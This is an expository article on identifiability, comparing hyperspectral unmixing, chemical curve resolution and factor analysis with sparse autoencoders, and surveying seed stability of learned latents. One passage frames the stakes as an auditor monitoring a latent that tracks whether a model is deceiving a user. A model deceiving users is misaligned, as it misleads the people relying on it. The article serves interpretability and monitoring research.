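# Lessons for neural network feature discovery from spectral unmixing, chemometrics and psychometrics

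## Splitting mixed signals into components, and what makes the answer unique

Many measurements are sums of several signals. One pixel of an aerial image can combine light from soil, grass and water. A detector in a chemistry laboratory records the combined absorbance of every compound in front of it. A pupil's score on an arithmetic test may depend on memory and verbal skill as well as skill with numbers. Researchers in these fields often have to work out both the hidden parts, here called components, and their amounts from the mixtures alone. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the early twentieth century, chemists since the early 1970s and remote-sensing researchers since the early 1990s.

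People who study artificial neural networks now face a similar problem. The internal state of a language model is a long list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits that list into components that researchers try to read as concepts. Researchers in the older fields found that infinitely many different splits can fit the same data perfectly, and they worked out which extra assumptions leave only one. How much of that knowledge transfers depends on whether the same assumptions hold inside a neural network.

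### One equation and its many solutions

The data form a table X, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each sample. We assume that X = WH, where each column of W is one component and each column of H lists how much of each component the corresponding sample contains. Real data also include an error term, which does not change the argument below.

Take a sensor that measures the share of light reflected in three bands, and a field with nothing in it but soil and grass. The spectra, printed here on their side, might look like this:

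| | Green | Red | Near-infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Grass | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Pixel 1 (75% soil, 25% grass) | 0.175 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| Pixel 2 (50% soil, 50% grass) | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Pixel 3 (25% soil, 75% grass) | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.550 |

An analyst who has only the three pixels could conclude that the components are soil and grass. She could just as well conclude that they are the spectra of pixel 1 and pixel 3, and that pixel 2 is half of each. This second answer reproduces all nine numbers exactly, its spectra lie between 0 and 1, and its amounts are non-negative and add up to 100%, so she cannot rule it out from the measurements.

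The general rule takes one line. For any invertible matrix T,

WH = (WT)(T⁻¹H).

The columns of WT are new components and the columns of T⁻¹H are new amounts, but the product of the two matrices is still WH. The two answers therefore fit equally well by any measure, however much data the analyst collects from pixels of this kind. In the example, T has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

Some choices of T are harmless because they only reorder the components or rescale them, for example by doubling a component and halving its amounts, or by flipping the sign of both. These matrices have exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so each component stays recognisable. Every other T is a problem because it mixes components with one another. With r components, T has r² entries, of which r only set the scale, leaving r² − r free numbers that determine the mixing. That is two numbers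 for two components and twenty for five.

Constraints reduce this freedom. A proposed "material" equal to four parts soil minus three parts grass would have a near-infrared reflectance of −0.2, which no surface has. A non-negativity constraint therefore rules it out, but does not rule out the analyst's pixel spectra. Such constraints often leave a range of answers, which chemists call the feasible region, rather than a single one.

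### What three older fields measure, and what they assume

Hyperspectral unmixing starts with images that record many narrow wavelength bands at each pixel. The spectrum of a pure material is called an endmember, and the fraction of a pixel that the material covers is its abundance. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, an overview by Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), uses the example of a pixel with 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree. Abundances cannot be negative and must sum to one, and endmembers are reflectances, so their values must lie between 0 and 1. Modeling a pixel's spectrum as the sum of its endmembers, weighted by abundance, assumes that each ray of light meets only one material before it reaches the sensor. This fails for grains mixed so finely that light bounces among several. Even where the model holds, an abundance is a share of area, not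 of mass. Rasti and colleagues also point out that someone has to decide what counts as an endmember. A brick may be one for a person mapping buildings, but a mixture of clay and sand for another purpose.

Chemists call their version of this problem curve resolution. In a typical experiment, a mixture travels through a column, its compounds come out at slightly different times, and a detector records their absorbance at many wavelengths. At low concentrations, each compound adds its own spectrum in proportion to its concentration, so the table of absorbance by time and wavelength has the form WH. Chemists require spectra and concentrations to be non-negative. They can often also require that a compound comes off the column in a single peak, or that the total amount of material in a closed reaction stays constant. These constraints come from chemistry and can be checked in a laboratory, whereas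 the other fields mostly lack constraints they can check.

Factor analysis starts with the scores of many people on many tests. The hidden components are factors, such as verbal ability. A loading is the weight of a factor in one test, and a factor score is one person's value on a factor. Each test also has a remainder that it shares with no other test. Psychologists usually assume that these remainders are uncorrelated and that the factors have unit variance. The simplest version also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. Under these assumptions, T can still be any rotation. Non-negativity can't narrow the choice, because a person can be below average on a trait, so analysts tend to follow a convention and choose the rotation in which each test loads on few factors. Fixing the loadings this way still does not fully determine anyone's factor scores.

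### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open model often used in research, the list has 768 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties such as "this text is in French" that correspond to directions in the space of activations. If an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength, then X = WH holds for activations too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this linear picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, which gives the equation weaker support here than it has in chemistry.

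The important difference from the older cases is that, under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a case small enough to calculate. Two features share one number, h. The first adds 1 to h when present, and the second subtracts 1. The reading for the first feature is h when h is positive and zero otherwise, and the reading for the second applies the same rule to −h. These readings fail only when both features are present, because then they cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in one input in ten thousand, so the readings recover about 99% of the variance of each feature. No purely linear reading recovers more than half.

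Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several things even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that methods built on the hypothesis can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. The hypothesis still explains the use of overcomplete methods, which have more components than dimensions. Shi and colleagues observe that conventional factor analysis, principal component analysis and independent component analysis cannot return more components than there are dimensions.

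The SAE is the usual choice. It has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of weights z, the code, which has one entry for each of a large number of latents. A dictionary D, with one direction per latent, then rebuilds the activation:

z = σ(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

Here E is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset and σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over many activations. Apart from the offset, D corresponds to W and the codes correspond to the columns of H. An unmixing program may solve for the amounts in each pixel separately, whereas an SAE predicts them in a single pass. This is fast enough for billions of tokens but is not guaranteed to find the best code for a given dictionary.

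The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original version sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and adds the sum of the code's weights to the loss as a penalty. Because of the scale freedom in T, training could lower this penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every weight and lengthening every dictionary direction to match. Designers therefore hold the directions at length one. The penalty also biases the remaining weights downward. Gated SAEs reduce this bias by using one step to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine how strongly, with the penalty on the first step only. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and pass values above it unchanged. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the k largest weights for each input, while BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number over a batch, so that complicated inputs can use more.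 Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself.

These dictionaries can be very large. Shi and colleagues list one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever used. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so it is not a count of the model's features.

### The same answer and the true answer

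Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents the fact that it is deceiving a user. She finds a sparse autoencoder latent that seems to track this, and she monitors it or suppresses it to steer the model's behaviour. If training the autoencoder again on the same activations yields no such latent, or one that is active on different inputs, her finding depends on the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls stability across runs a "bare minimum" for such high-stakes uses.

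To measure this, they also trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M, changing only the seed, and paired up the latents from different runs by direction. Paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The codes agreed less well, so two runs with fairly similar dictionaries can still describe the same token quite differently. The latents active in both runs made up 0.40 of those active in either, or about 23 shared latents out of 40.

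Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features persist across seeds, whereas Shi and colleagues cite a pair of dictionaries in which 94% of the latents in one had a partner in the other with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share that matches depends on the training recipe and on how close a match must be to count, so no single figure holds for SAEs in general.

Components are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix them, up to harmless changes of order, scale and sometimes sign. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims within this definition. Statistical, or run-to-run, identifiability means that any two solutions that minimise the expected loss agree, up to a permitted set of simple changes and an error of at most ε. Structural identifiability means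 that every such solution agrees, to within the same kind of tolerance, with the hidden quantities that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability under mild conditions, but the reverse does not hold.

Their example of the gap is a regression. Suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and several analysts each fit a straight line by least squares. With enough data, they all get y = x − 1/6. This line is perfectly reproducible, but it predicts −1/6 at x = 0, although y is never negative. The analysts agree because they all used the same fitting rule. Similarly, if an SAE produced identical latents on every run, we would still need separate evidence to know whether those latents match what the network represents.

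Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can test the structural identifiability of SAEs only on artificial data or on the few properties they know in advance. They can, however, measure run-to-run identifiability on real activations. Poor agreement between runs is informative because two substantially different dictionaries cannot both match one true list. But it does not by itself show a lack of identifiability, since the formal definitions concern exact minimisers and unlimited data, and two real runs may differ merely because neither reached a minimum.

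Both definitions apply to a distribution of data, a family of models, a loss, and a rule for reading the components off the trained model, taken together. A data set by itself therefore has no unique decomposition. For example, the soil and grass pixels admit a range of answers under non-negativity and a sum of one. Principal component analysis, applied to the same nine numbers without first subtracting the mean, gives one answer, up to sign, because it requires components at right angles that capture as much of the data as possible in turn. But its first component has entries all of one sign, so the second, which must be at right angles to it, has both positive and negative entries and cannot be the spectrum of soil, grass or any other material.

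A sparsity criterion can go wrong in a similar way. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues with two features at right angles, where the second occurs only together with the first, as "the word *short*" occurs only with "begins with S". The correct dictionary has one direction for each feature. If we add a fraction δ of the first direction to the second, which amounts to applying a mixing matrix T, and adjust the encoder to match, reconstruction stays perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. But when both features are present, the sum of the code's entries falls from 2 to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty favours the wrong dictionary. At δ = 1 the latent for "begins with S" does not activate on *short*, and the other latent represents both features. (If the directions are held at length one, the sum at δ = 1 is about 1.4 instead of 1, still below 2.)

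This small family does not prove that a full training run must end there, but Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. A latent for words beginning with S failed to respond to *short*, while a latent specific to that word did respond. Removing the specific latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. This is only one case, but it is well examined and is evidence that the mixing occurs in practice.

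### How many components, in how many dimensions

The four kinds of data also differ in shape. The mineral scene in the table below is the Cuprite district in Nevada, which a NASA sensor recorded from the air. Analysts commonly keep 188 bands and look for about a dozen minerals. The fluorescence data come from solutions of three amino acids. The test battery is a set of 24 tests that Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford gave to schoolchildren in the 1930s, and psychologists commonly fit four factors to it. Nelson and colleagues trained the SAE on Pythia-160M.

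When there are fewer components than dimensions and no component is a mixture of the others, least squares gives a unique H once W is known. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, infinitely many codes reconstruct the same activation even when the dictionary is fixed, and only the sparsity rule selects among them. Remote sensing has a partial precedent in what Rasti and colleagues call semi-supervised unmixing, where the analyst explains each pixel with a few spectra from an overcomplete library. But that library contains spectra of known materials, whereas an SAE has to learn its dictionary from the activations.

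| Data | Measured dimensions | Components | Components per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral scene (Cuprite) | 188 bands | about 12 endmembers | 0.06 |
| Fluorescence of amino acids | 201 emission wavelengths, at each of 61 excitation wavelengths | 3 compounds | 0.015 (emission only) |
| Test battery (Holzinger and Swineford) | 24 tests | 4 factors | 0.17 |
| SAE on Pythia-160M | 768 activation entries | 4,096 latents, 40 active per input | 5.3 |

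## Two overlapping chemicals and the range of solutions that fit

Lawton and Sylvestre (1971), in *Self Modeling Curve Resolution*, studied the smallest version of the problem, in which several samples contain the same two compounds in different proportions and neither compound has a reference spectrum. Their method returned a band of spectra for each compound, with the true one somewhere inside the band, rather than the single spectrum a curve-fitting program would normally return. They also found mild restrictions on the spectra under which each band shrinks to a single curve.

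An example with three wavelengths can be solved by hand. Suppose two compounds have the pure spectra (4, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4). One sample is 75% the first compound and 25% the second, and the other sample is the reverse. The chemist sees only the spectra that the instrument records for the two samples, (3.25, 3, 1.75) and (1.75, 3, 3.25).

The true spectra reproduce the six numbers exactly, but so do (5, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 5), and so do the two samples themselves if she treats each as a pure compound. With these three pairs, the first sample is 75%, 65% and 100% component one, respectively.

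### Deriving the feasible region

Since there are two components and two different samples, each component has to be a weighted sum of the samples. The scale is free, so we can set each component's middle value to 3. (That value can't be zero, because the only weighted sums with a zero in the middle are multiples of (1, 0, −1), which has a negative entry.) Every candidate then has the form

(2.5 + t, 3, 2.5 − t),

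and a single number t describes it. The true spectra have t = 1.5 and t = −1.5. The samples have t = 0.75 and t = −0.75.

Two constraints limit t. Absorbances cannot be negative, so t must lie between −2.5 and 2.5. Amounts cannot be negative either, which means that both samples must lie between the two components on the scale of t. If t₁ belongs to component one and t₂ to component two, then

0.75 ≤ t₁ ≤ 2.5 and −2.5 ≤ t₂ ≤ −0.75.

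Every pair in this rectangle fits perfectly, and no other pair does, except for the same pairs with the two components' names swapped. The band for component one runs from (3.25, 3, 1.75) to (5, 3, 0).

The share of component one in the first sample is (0.75 − t₂)/(t₁ − t₂). It reaches 100% when t₁ = 0.75. Its minimum is 46%, when component one is (5, 3, 0) and component two is the second sample. A few perfect fits can easily miss a large part of this range, as the three answers above did when they suggested a minimum of 65%, because the components in each were mirror images.

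In *Does the signal contribution function attain its extrema on the boundary*, Neymeyr, Golshan and colleagues derive the same kind of rectangle for two-component mixtures with any number of wavelengths and samples. Their formulas show that the spectrum of one component determines the relative amounts of the other across the samples. In the example, the amounts of component one in the two samples are in the ratio (0.75 − t₂) : (−0.75 − t₂), which does not involve t₁. A chemist who looks up the second compound's spectrum can therefore calculate that the first sample has three times as much of the first compound as the second sample has, without knowing what the first compound is.

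The purest samples set the inner edges of the rectangle, and zeros in the spectra set the outer edges. The band for a compound disappears when the two edges meet, which happens if some sample contains only that compound and only the other compound absorbs at some wavelength. Gillis and Rajkó (2022) show in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that, for two components, the whole solution is unique if and only if both compounds meet both conditions.

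If they don't, the chemist can add a criterion that selects one point of the region. A minimum-volume criterion, which selects components as close together as the data allow, would wrongly select the two samples here. A preference for zeros would select (5, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 5), which is also wrong.

*Exploring the effects of Lx-norm penalty terms in multivariate curve resolution methods* (Mani-Varnosfaderani and Masroor, 2019) mapped such preferences across whole feasible regions, using simulated chromatography data. The sum of a spectrum's values (the L1 norm) mostly sloped towards the true solution. The number of non-zero values (the L0 norm) was flat inside the region and, in the simplest case, fell from 26 to 14 only at the edge, so an optimiser starting inside would have no slope to follow. But the true spectra in these simulations contained many zeros. In the example above, where the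 true spectra contain none, an L1 penalty on spectra scaled to a maximum of 1 would reproducibly give the chemist the wrong answer, (5, 3, 0).

### Three components and more

With three components, the candidates lie in a plane instead of on a line. The samples are points in this plane, and the smallest polygon around them is the inner boundary. The non-negative spectra form a larger polygon, the outer boundary. A solution is a triangle that contains the inner polygon and fits inside the outer one, with one component at each corner. A component's feasible region is the set of all positions its corner can take in such triangles.

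Borgen and Kowalski published an exact construction of this region in 1985. According to Gillis and Rajkó, chemists found the mathematics hard and cited the paper for twenty years without developing the method further, until Rajkó and István reworked it with tools from computational geometry. Polygon inflation, a later numerical method, starts with a small polygon inside the region and pushes new corners out to the boundary until they trace its outline. It is faster and more accurate than testing every point on a grid.

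The corners of the triangle constrain one another, which can narrow the range of solutions. Gillis and Rajkó give an example in which the outer polygon is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the samples are at (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). No sample is pure, but only one triangle fits, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The same dependence makes a popular shortcut unreliable. Many chemists find the solutions in which a component accounts for the largest and smallest shares of the signal, and treat them as the limits of its band. Neymeyr and colleagues proved that this works for two components, but for three they constructed a noise-free reaction in which one of these solutions lies in the interior of the feasible region. An SAE has thousands of components, while exact methods for mapping the region can handle only about four, according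 to Gillis and Rajkó. Sampling methods can handle more.

### Resolving one component when the others stay ambiguous

Often only one compound matters, and it may be recoverable even if the rest are not. In 1995, Rolf Manne gave conditions for this in chromatography, where each compound leaves the column during its own window of time. If every compound that overlaps with the target also appears outside the target's window, a chemist can learn the interfering signals there and recover how the target's concentration changes over time. If each interfering compound is absent from some part of the target's window, the chemist can recover the target's spectrum.

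A small peak buried under a broad one meets only the first condition, so she can recover its concentration profile but not its spectrum. The reverse is true for the broad peak. These results rely on knowing when each compound is present and do not use non-negativity.

Gillis and Rajkó proved related results for non-negative components. They proved that a compound's spectrum is identifiable if some sample contains that compound alone and the other spectra are linearly independent at the wavelengths where it does not absorb. They also showed that when the second condition fails, a spectrum can appear in every solution close to the true one and still be absent from a more distant solution that fits the data exactly. In their example, three compounds have the spectra (2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2), and each is measured alone. Any solution close to this one must contain the first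 spectrum. But the components (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) also reproduce the data exactly, and in that solution the first spectrum is the sum of the first two components.

These theorems assume that the number of components equals the rank of the data, so they do not cover an overcomplete SAE. A simpler negative result does carry over. Suppose latent A is active on every input where latent B is active, with weights a and b and directions d_A and d_B. Then, for any small ε,

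a·d_A + b·d_B = (a − εb)·d_A + b·(d_B + εd_A).

The reconstruction is unchanged, the weights stay non-negative and no additional latent becomes active. Gillis and Rajkó use this step to show that a component is not identifiable if its support contains another component's support. The step works for any number of components and does not need a non-negative dictionary, so it applies to SAEs whenever the encoder can produce the new weights. The mixing of "begins with S" and "the word *short*" in the previous section is an example.

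### The displacement test

Paatero, Eberly and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions*, describe a test that does not need a map of the whole region. They analyse air pollution, where the components are sources such as coal burning, sea salt and soil. Their program minimises Q, the sum of squared errors after dividing each error by the uncertainty of that measurement. The test works as follows:

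1. Move one entry of one component away from its fitted value.
2. Hold it there and refit everything else.
3. Record how much Q has risen, and repeat with larger moves until the rise reaches a chosen limit.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction.

In the two-compound example, an analyst could start from the true answer and raise the first value of component one from 4 to 4.5. After refitting, the component is (4.5, 3, 0.5), the amounts have changed and the error is still zero. The first value can go as high as 5, where the third value reaches zero, or as low as 3.25, where the first sample becomes 100% component one. The same test on the third value gives limits of 0 and 1.75. Each limit applies to one value at a time. For example, (5, 3, 1.75) combines two upper limits and is not a possible component.

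With noisy data, the range of solutions that fit depends on how large a rise in Q the analyst accepts. Paatero and colleagues typically use limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32, but they find no general rule, because real data also depart from the model in ways the stated uncertainties don't cover. More data reduce the effect of random error, and often that of rotational ambiguity too, since larger data sets tend to contain more zeros, but they don't reduce the error from using the wrong model.

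If Q falls during a displacement in this test, the original fit was not the best one, and the analyst has to start again. If two components gradually exchange identities while Q barely changes, all the solutions between the two arrangements are also acceptable, and the analyst can't single out one as correct. Before this test, many atmospheric scientists varied a single rotation parameter and observed how the components changed. Paatero and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower limit on the uncertainty, because it follows one path through a region with many dimensions.

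### Retraining with new seeds

The most common check on SAEs is to train again from a different random start, and chemists do the same with their models. In *Unlocking new capabilities in the analysis of GC×GC-TOFMS data*, Schneide, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) fitted each model 50 times to measurements of salicylic and adipic acid, then used the low concentrations to predict a high one. With standard curve resolution, the middle half of the errors ran from −50% to +10% for salicylic acid and from −50% to +50% for adipic acid. A more constrained method with a unique solution kept them within about 2%, although it fitted the data slightly less well. They also computed the standard method's feasible region and found that it was large, which explains the spread.

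Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the corresponding experiment on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the dictionary. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M.

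They then trained seven more Pythia SAEs. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs they added. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

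Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. All runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a dictionary direction whose cosine similarity with that latent's direction was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

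By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of runs. Their separate comparison of models and layers found 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer, dictionary size and k, so the shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those for stable latents. Unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

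Gerasimov and colleagues next switched off either a random group of stable latents or a random group of unstable ones four times as large. The larger size more than made up for unstable latents firing less often. Removing the unstable latents hardly changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions when the SAE's output replaced the original activations. Removing the stable latents did much more damage. This shows that unstable latents matter little on average, but not that an auditor can ignore them, because a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour would also have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

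#### Are the unstable latents mixtures within a shared subspace?

If unstable latents are arbitrary mixtures of the same underlying directions, as with the matrix T in the previous section, then different runs should find different latents that span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this. The leading directions among one run's unstable latents described those of another run about as well as their own. But this shared subspace is large, so knowing it narrows down an unstable latent only loosely. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies, was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents.

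They also built an artificial data set to test whether this kind of mixing could cause instability. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them point in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly on every run, but the latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly.

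This result partly supports the explanation. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so if a run had twenty latents spread around the plane, nearly every direction in the plane would have a match. The low rate suggests that the learned latents bunch together or lean out of the plane, in which case mixing within the plane is only part of the explanation.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the twenty directions. They took inputs with exactly one unstable latent active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and grouped the results into clusters. The cluster centres came much closer to the true features. However, fixing these directions in the dictionary and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance, so this measure of fit gave no basis for preferring the true features, even though the data contained information about them.

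#### Training time and type of SAE

Longer training helps only up to a point. Between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the unstable share first fell and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Unfinished training is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The type of SAE made a larger difference, as these results for GPT-2 layer 7 show:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
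|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several values of k) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
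| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. That trade-off can't fully explain the differences in stability, because the L1 SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 have nearly the same explained variance but stable shares of 76% and 62%. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between L1 SAEs than between TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

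The chemistry simulations suggest that L1 latents are more stable because an L1 penalty ranks solutions that have the same number of non-zero entries, whereas a fixed count treats them all alike. This is only an analogy, since the chemists penalised the spectra and an SAE penalises the code. Greater stability also does not make the L1 latents more accurate. In the *short* example, the L1 penalty would favour the wrong dictionary on every run.

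Results also vary between models. On layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, only 0.5% of latents were unstable in a dictionary of 16,384. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, but this evidently does not hold everywhere. The high stable shares reflect something about trained models, since they fall sharply for SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

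Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, this dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Researchers dispute whether latents should have to recur across runs, but the result confirms that noticeably different dictionaries can fit about equally well.

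### How similar is similar enough?

All these percentages depend on the cosine threshold of 0.7. Psychologists have long used the same measure, under the name of Tucker's congruence coefficient, to decide whether two studies have found the same factor. For two lists of loadings a and b it is

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²).

*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* reports that proposed cut-offs fall between 0.80 and 0.95 and are mostly rules of thumb. One common rule, based on practitioners' judgments of pairs of factors, treats values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and only values above 0.95 as equality.

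SAE researchers are thus more lenient than psychologists. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of a latent's squared length is perpendicular to its partner. Such a match is still very unlikely to be accidental, because the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically below 0.1 in absolute value. It shows that the two latents are related, but not that they are the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowers the stable share for every type of SAE but doesn't change how the types rank.

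Solutions that pass even a strict similarity threshold can differ in ways that matter. In the two-compound example, the two ends of component one's band, (3.25, 3, 1.75) and (5, 3, 0), have a cosine of 0.91, and the true spectrum has a cosine of almost 0.98 with each of them. The SAE rule would count every answer in the band as the same component, even though its estimated amount in the first sample ranges from 46% to 100%. Spectra with only positive values always point in broadly similar directions, so these numbers do not transfer to SAEs, but comparing directions alone can miss large differences in the code there too. Nelson and colleagues saw this in the experiment described earlier, where the codes agreed less well than the dictionaries.

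### What retraining misses, and whether a displacement test would help

Gillis and Rajkó note that rerunning an algorithm from different starting points can show that a solution is not unique but cannot, in general, generate the full set of solutions. Each run gives one point in the feasible region, and training may favour some parts of that region over others. Moreover, 96 points are very few for a region with thousands of dimensions. Even if all runs agree, other dictionaries may fit equally well.

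Differences between seeds can also overstate the ambiguity. Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to the many local optima of the training loss, and some of these optima may fit worse than others. A comparison between seeds therefore needs to report how closely the losses agree as well as how closely the latents agree.

Both SAE studies relied on retraining. Researchers could adapt the displacement test to SAEs to look for the limits directly. They would turn one latent's direction by a small angle, hold it fixed, retrain the rest and measure the loss, then repeat with larger angles. They could turn it towards the latent's nearest counterpart in another run, or towards a latent that it may have absorbed. Paatero and colleagues move a single entry, but that would make little sense for a direction with 768 entries and a fixed length.

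Testing all 16,384 latents would take a lot of compute, but she could test only the few she wants to rely on. ESAT, a software package for pollution analysis, already lets users choose which features to displace. Refitting may also take less compute than training from scratch. Gerasimov and colleagues tuned their pooled dictionaries on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for a full run.

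A harder problem is that one latent in 16,384 contributes very little to the total loss. If the displaced latent becomes useless, the SAE can stop activating it, so after a full refit the loss can never rise by more than it would if that latent were deleted. For many unstable latents this increase is tiny, and a fixed limit on the total loss would let them turn to any angle. The limit would have to be a fraction of the increase caused by deleting the latent. Another latent could also rotate into the vacated direction, as when two pollution sources swap identities. The loss would then recover although the original feature was never in doubt, so the researcher would have to check for such replacements or forbid them.

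Imperfect retraining would also distort the result. If the refit stops short of the best solution, the loss appears to rise too early and the measured range is too narrow. If the loss falls below its starting value, the original SAE was not at a minimum, which is quite likely for a network of this size. The four-wavelength example of Gillis and Rajkó also shows that a component may be immovable near one solution and missing from another. Paatero and colleagues address part of this problem by resampling the data many times and displacing entries around each new fit. The equivalent for SAEs would be to train from several seeds to find separate solutions, then run displacement tests to measure how far each one extends.

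## Minerals mapped from the air and the use of pure samples

In the two-chemical example, a sample containing only one compound fixes one edge of the feasible region. Remote-sensing researchers have built a family of methods on such pure samples and worked out how much mixing a scene can contain before its components become ambiguous. Their usual test case is the Cuprite scene, where hot, acidic water altered the desert rocks and left clay and sulfate minerals at the surface.

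### The scene and its reference map

NASA's AVIRIS sensor records 224 wavelength bands between about 370 and 2,480 nanometres. Most researchers use a 250 × 190 pixel crop, which *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2017) describes in detail. They discard 36 bands that are too noisy or absorbed by water, which leaves 188 numbers for each of the 47,500 pixels.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has studied Cuprite, Nevada, since 1990, partly because the desert surface changes little from year to year, according to its *Mineral map derived from AVIRIS data obtained over Cuprite, Nevada*. To map the minerals, USGS scientists compare each pixel's spectrum with laboratory spectra of known minerals and look for matching absorption features. This is easier than blind unmixing, where the analyst has no reference spectra.

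In *Ground-Truthing AVIRIS Mineral Mapping at Cuprite, Nevada*, Swayze, Clark and colleagues describe checking a map of 18 minerals in the field. They collected 60 samples and sent 28 of them, covering 17 mineral types, for X-ray diffraction, which identifies minerals by their crystal structure. The early results confirmed 12 minerals and revealed a few mistakes. For example, a sample from an area mapped as opal was quartz and chalcedony. The map was wrong there because opal and chalcedony share an absorption feature. The team sampled the places with the strongest mineral signatures, so the check provides little evidence about mixed pixels.

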